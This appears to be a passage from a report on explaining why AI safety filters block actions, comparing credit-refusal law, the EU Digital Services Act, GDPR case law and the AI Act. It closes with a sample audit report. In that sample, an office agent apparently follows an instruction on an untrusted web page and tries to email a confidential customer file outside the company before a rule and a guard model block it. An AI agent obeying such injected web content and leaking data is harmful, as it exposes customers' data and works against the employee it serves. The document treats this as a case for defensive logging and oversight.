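Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on length of residence, 7 on age of car and 2 on payment history. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on payment history, 13 on length of residence and 8 on age of car. A lender that listed two reasons would name residence and the car under the first comparison, and payment history and residence under the second. Because the points add up, these gaps are the Shapley values for the two baselines. Shapley values for a guard model depend on the baseline in the same way.

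The applicant can't learn from either list how to get the loan. Under the first method, length of residence is the main reason, but raising its score to the average of 20 points would bring the total only to 95. The lender doesn't even have to state which way a factor counted, since the CFPB allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Lenders usually list only a few reasons. Regulation B sets no number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no evidence for that figure, though a list of 20 factors would be hard to use. A lender that keeps the list short must still include every factor that was a principal reason.

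Some of the commentary applies almost directly to safety filters. If a lender refuses every applicant who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason, much as a rule attribution identifies the rule that was applied. If a lender uses both a score and a human review, the reasons must come from whichever one the application failed, or from both if the score was borderline and a person then refused the application. A list of the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough, because the lender has to explain its own decision. Similarly, an account of why a classifier labelled a file confidential doesn't explain why the filter blocked the email.

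### Complex credit models

A neural network has no points for the lender to compare. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if the model makes those reasons hard to identify. In a second circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if it wasn't the real one.

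The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the Bureau does not intend to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, and withdrawing them did not change the regulation or the commentary. A lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants accurate reasons, but it has less guidance on which methods of finding those reasons the CFPB would accept.

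### Reasons for removing content

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to companies that store information for their users. They must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict the user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing a post, making it harder to find and suspending an account.

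The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the law or contract term, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that the explanation must fit the specific case and identify which aspect of the content is the problem. On that reading, "Your video violated our policy on harmful content" would not be enough.

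The law covers more than social media. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists cloud and web hosting among the services the law covers, but only online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database.

### A credit assessment that did not match its explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified in court as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had found that she could not afford the payments. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. However, the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

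The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. As under Regulation B, a plausible account is not enough. The company has to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it gave CK.

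An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person has to be able to understand which data the company used and how, and the company must explain this even if its model is complicated.

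The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. Regulation B does not require this kind of counterfactual about the verdict. Such a counterfactual would have shown the applicant in the table that 15 more points for residence were not enough to change the verdict.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that raises this objection must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law may not automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved.

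This right applies only when the decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. The person affected can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

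Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. It excludes the second entry in that list, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. A filter that stops a robot from operating the wrong switch in an electricity network would therefore probably be excluded.

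The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force a week earlier. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are regulated products or their safety components. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right it grants has formally applied since August 2026.

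It is unclear how far people can use the right before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. If courts apply this exemption to Article 86, people may have no right to an explanation for many existing systems even after 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

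### What the supervisor of a machine must know

The European Union also used the Omnibus to move machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including one on keeping logs, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission does not have to reproduce Article 86.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine that a person supervises remotely must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention. These requirements do not entitle the supervisor to a reason each time a filter slows the machine down. For machines whose behaviour evolves through learning, the regulation separately requires the control system to record data on safety-related decisions.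 The manufacturer must be able to show these records to an authority for a year.

### Which blocked actions need reasons by law?

The table applies these laws to several actions that a system might block or reverse.

| Action | Person who is the subject | Legal duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The office agent emails a customer file outside the company | None | None |
| A warehouse robot drives at 1.2 metres per second | None | None, but its supervisor may be entitled to an alert |
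| An insurer's agent pays a claim, and a filter blocks it because of the claimant's data | The claimant | Probably the GDPR, if the effect is significant and no person makes the decision |
| An agent uploads a file, and the hosting service removes it for breaking its terms | The account holder | Digital Services Act |
| An agent applies for a loan on someone's behalf, and the lender refuses | The applicant | Regulation B in the United States |
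| A recruitment system rejects a candidate, and a manager accepts the result | The candidate | Article 86, subject to the doubts about dates |

Blocking the email inconveniences the employee, but the filter evaluated the email rather than the employee. The employer is also not a hosting service removing the employee's content. If the filter had stopped the loan application before it reached the lender, Regulation B would not apply either, because the lender would have made no decision.

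A blocked action can still lead to a decision about a person later. If a company counts blocked emails when it assesses its staff, an employee might have a right to an explanation as the subject of that assessment. If the log recorded only "policy violation", nobody could show that the agent had followed instructions on a malicious web page without the employee's knowledge. A company therefore has a reason to keep good records even when no law requires it to explain the block.

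### A report on the blocked email

Suppose the company checks outgoing emails with both the combined written rule and the guard model from case A, which reacted mainly to a confidential file being sent to an outside recipient. Either check can block an email. The table is a full report on the office agent's email and labels each line by its origin. The system recorded the "logged" lines at the time, a program worked out the "computed" lines afterwards, and a language model wrote the lines of "generated text".

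| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Look up the supplier's terms and update the customer's record | Logged |
| Proposed action | Email the customer file to an address outside the company | Logged |
| Verdict | Blocked by the written rule and by the guard | Logged |
| Rule and version | Outgoing data, version 12: deny an email to an outside recipient if untrusted input has influenced it and sensitive data has flowed into it | Logged |
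| Facts used by the rule | Recipient outside the company (address list); web page untrusted (source label); customer file confidential (classifier, version 3); agent had read both (session graph) | Logged |
| Guard and version | Version 2.3: score 0.90, limit 0.50 | Logged |
| Check of the rule | The same facts give the same denial, and making any one of the three conditions false lifts it | Computed |
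| Contributions to the guard's score | File 0.425 and recipient 0.425, compared with a public file sent to a colleague, which scores 0.05 | Computed |
| Smallest change that both checks would have allowed | Send the same file to a colleague: the rule permits it, and the guard's score is 0.15 | Computed |
| Changes that would not have been enough | Attach a public file instead: the rule still denies it. Start again without the web page: the guard's score is still 0.90 | Computed |
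| Fallback | The email was not sent. The agent received a denial message and updated the customer's record | Logged |
| Possible source of the problem | "The web page appears to contain an instruction to send the file." | Generated text |
| Message to the employee | "The filter stopped the agent from sending a customer file outside the company. The customer's record is up to date." | Generated text |

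The smallest change has to satisfy both checks. A report on the guard alone would have suggested attaching a public file, which also scores 0.15, but the rule would still have denied the email because it counts everything the agent has read. A report on the rule alone would have suggested starting again without the web page, and the guard would then have blocked the email. Among these single changes, only a different recipient satisfies both checks.

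That change is also not a recommendation, because the employee only wanted an up-to-date record. An auditor can see from the line where the filter's limit was, and the employee can see from the fallback line that the work is done.

How to check a line in the report depends on its origin. An engineer can check a computed line by rerunning the same rule or guard on the logged entries. A logged line is reliable evidence of what the filter received, but the information it received may be wrong, so the report records the source of each fact.

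The two generated lines need different checks. A reader can check the message to the employee against the lines above it. The company could also produce that message from a fixed template, which would prevent invented reasons such as malware. The line about the web page is about something that neither the rule nor the guard examined. It may well be true, but somebody has to open the page to find out, and even if true, it would not be the reason for the verdict.

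If a guard writes a rationale before its verdict, the report should mark that text as both logged and generated. The log proves that the guard wrote the rationale before the verdict, but not that the rationale determined the verdict.

A report on the warehouse robot could have the same structure. It would give the proposed speed, the length of clear floor the robot needed, the length its sensors could confirm, and the speed or braking command the filter returned. It should also include the time of each sensor reading, so an investigator can see whether the filter was using old information.

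Someone can fill in the computed lines months later only if the company has kept the right versions of the rule, the classifier and the guard. Once the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep those logs for at least six months. A company that keeps its logs but overwrites its guard every month could prove that the email scored 0.90 without being able to work out why.

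### Who should see which lines

Detailed reasons can also reveal a filter's limits. A company can reduce this risk by giving each reader only the detail they need. The agent could receive the violated condition and a permitted next step, without scores or thresholds. The employee could receive the short message and a way to dispute the block, and the operator and auditor could see the whole report. The shorter versions can leave out a lot, but any reasons they give must be the real ones. If the employee disputes the block, someone with access to the full report can check the short message against it, much as the CJEU expects an authority or court to examine a trade secret that the person concerned may not see.
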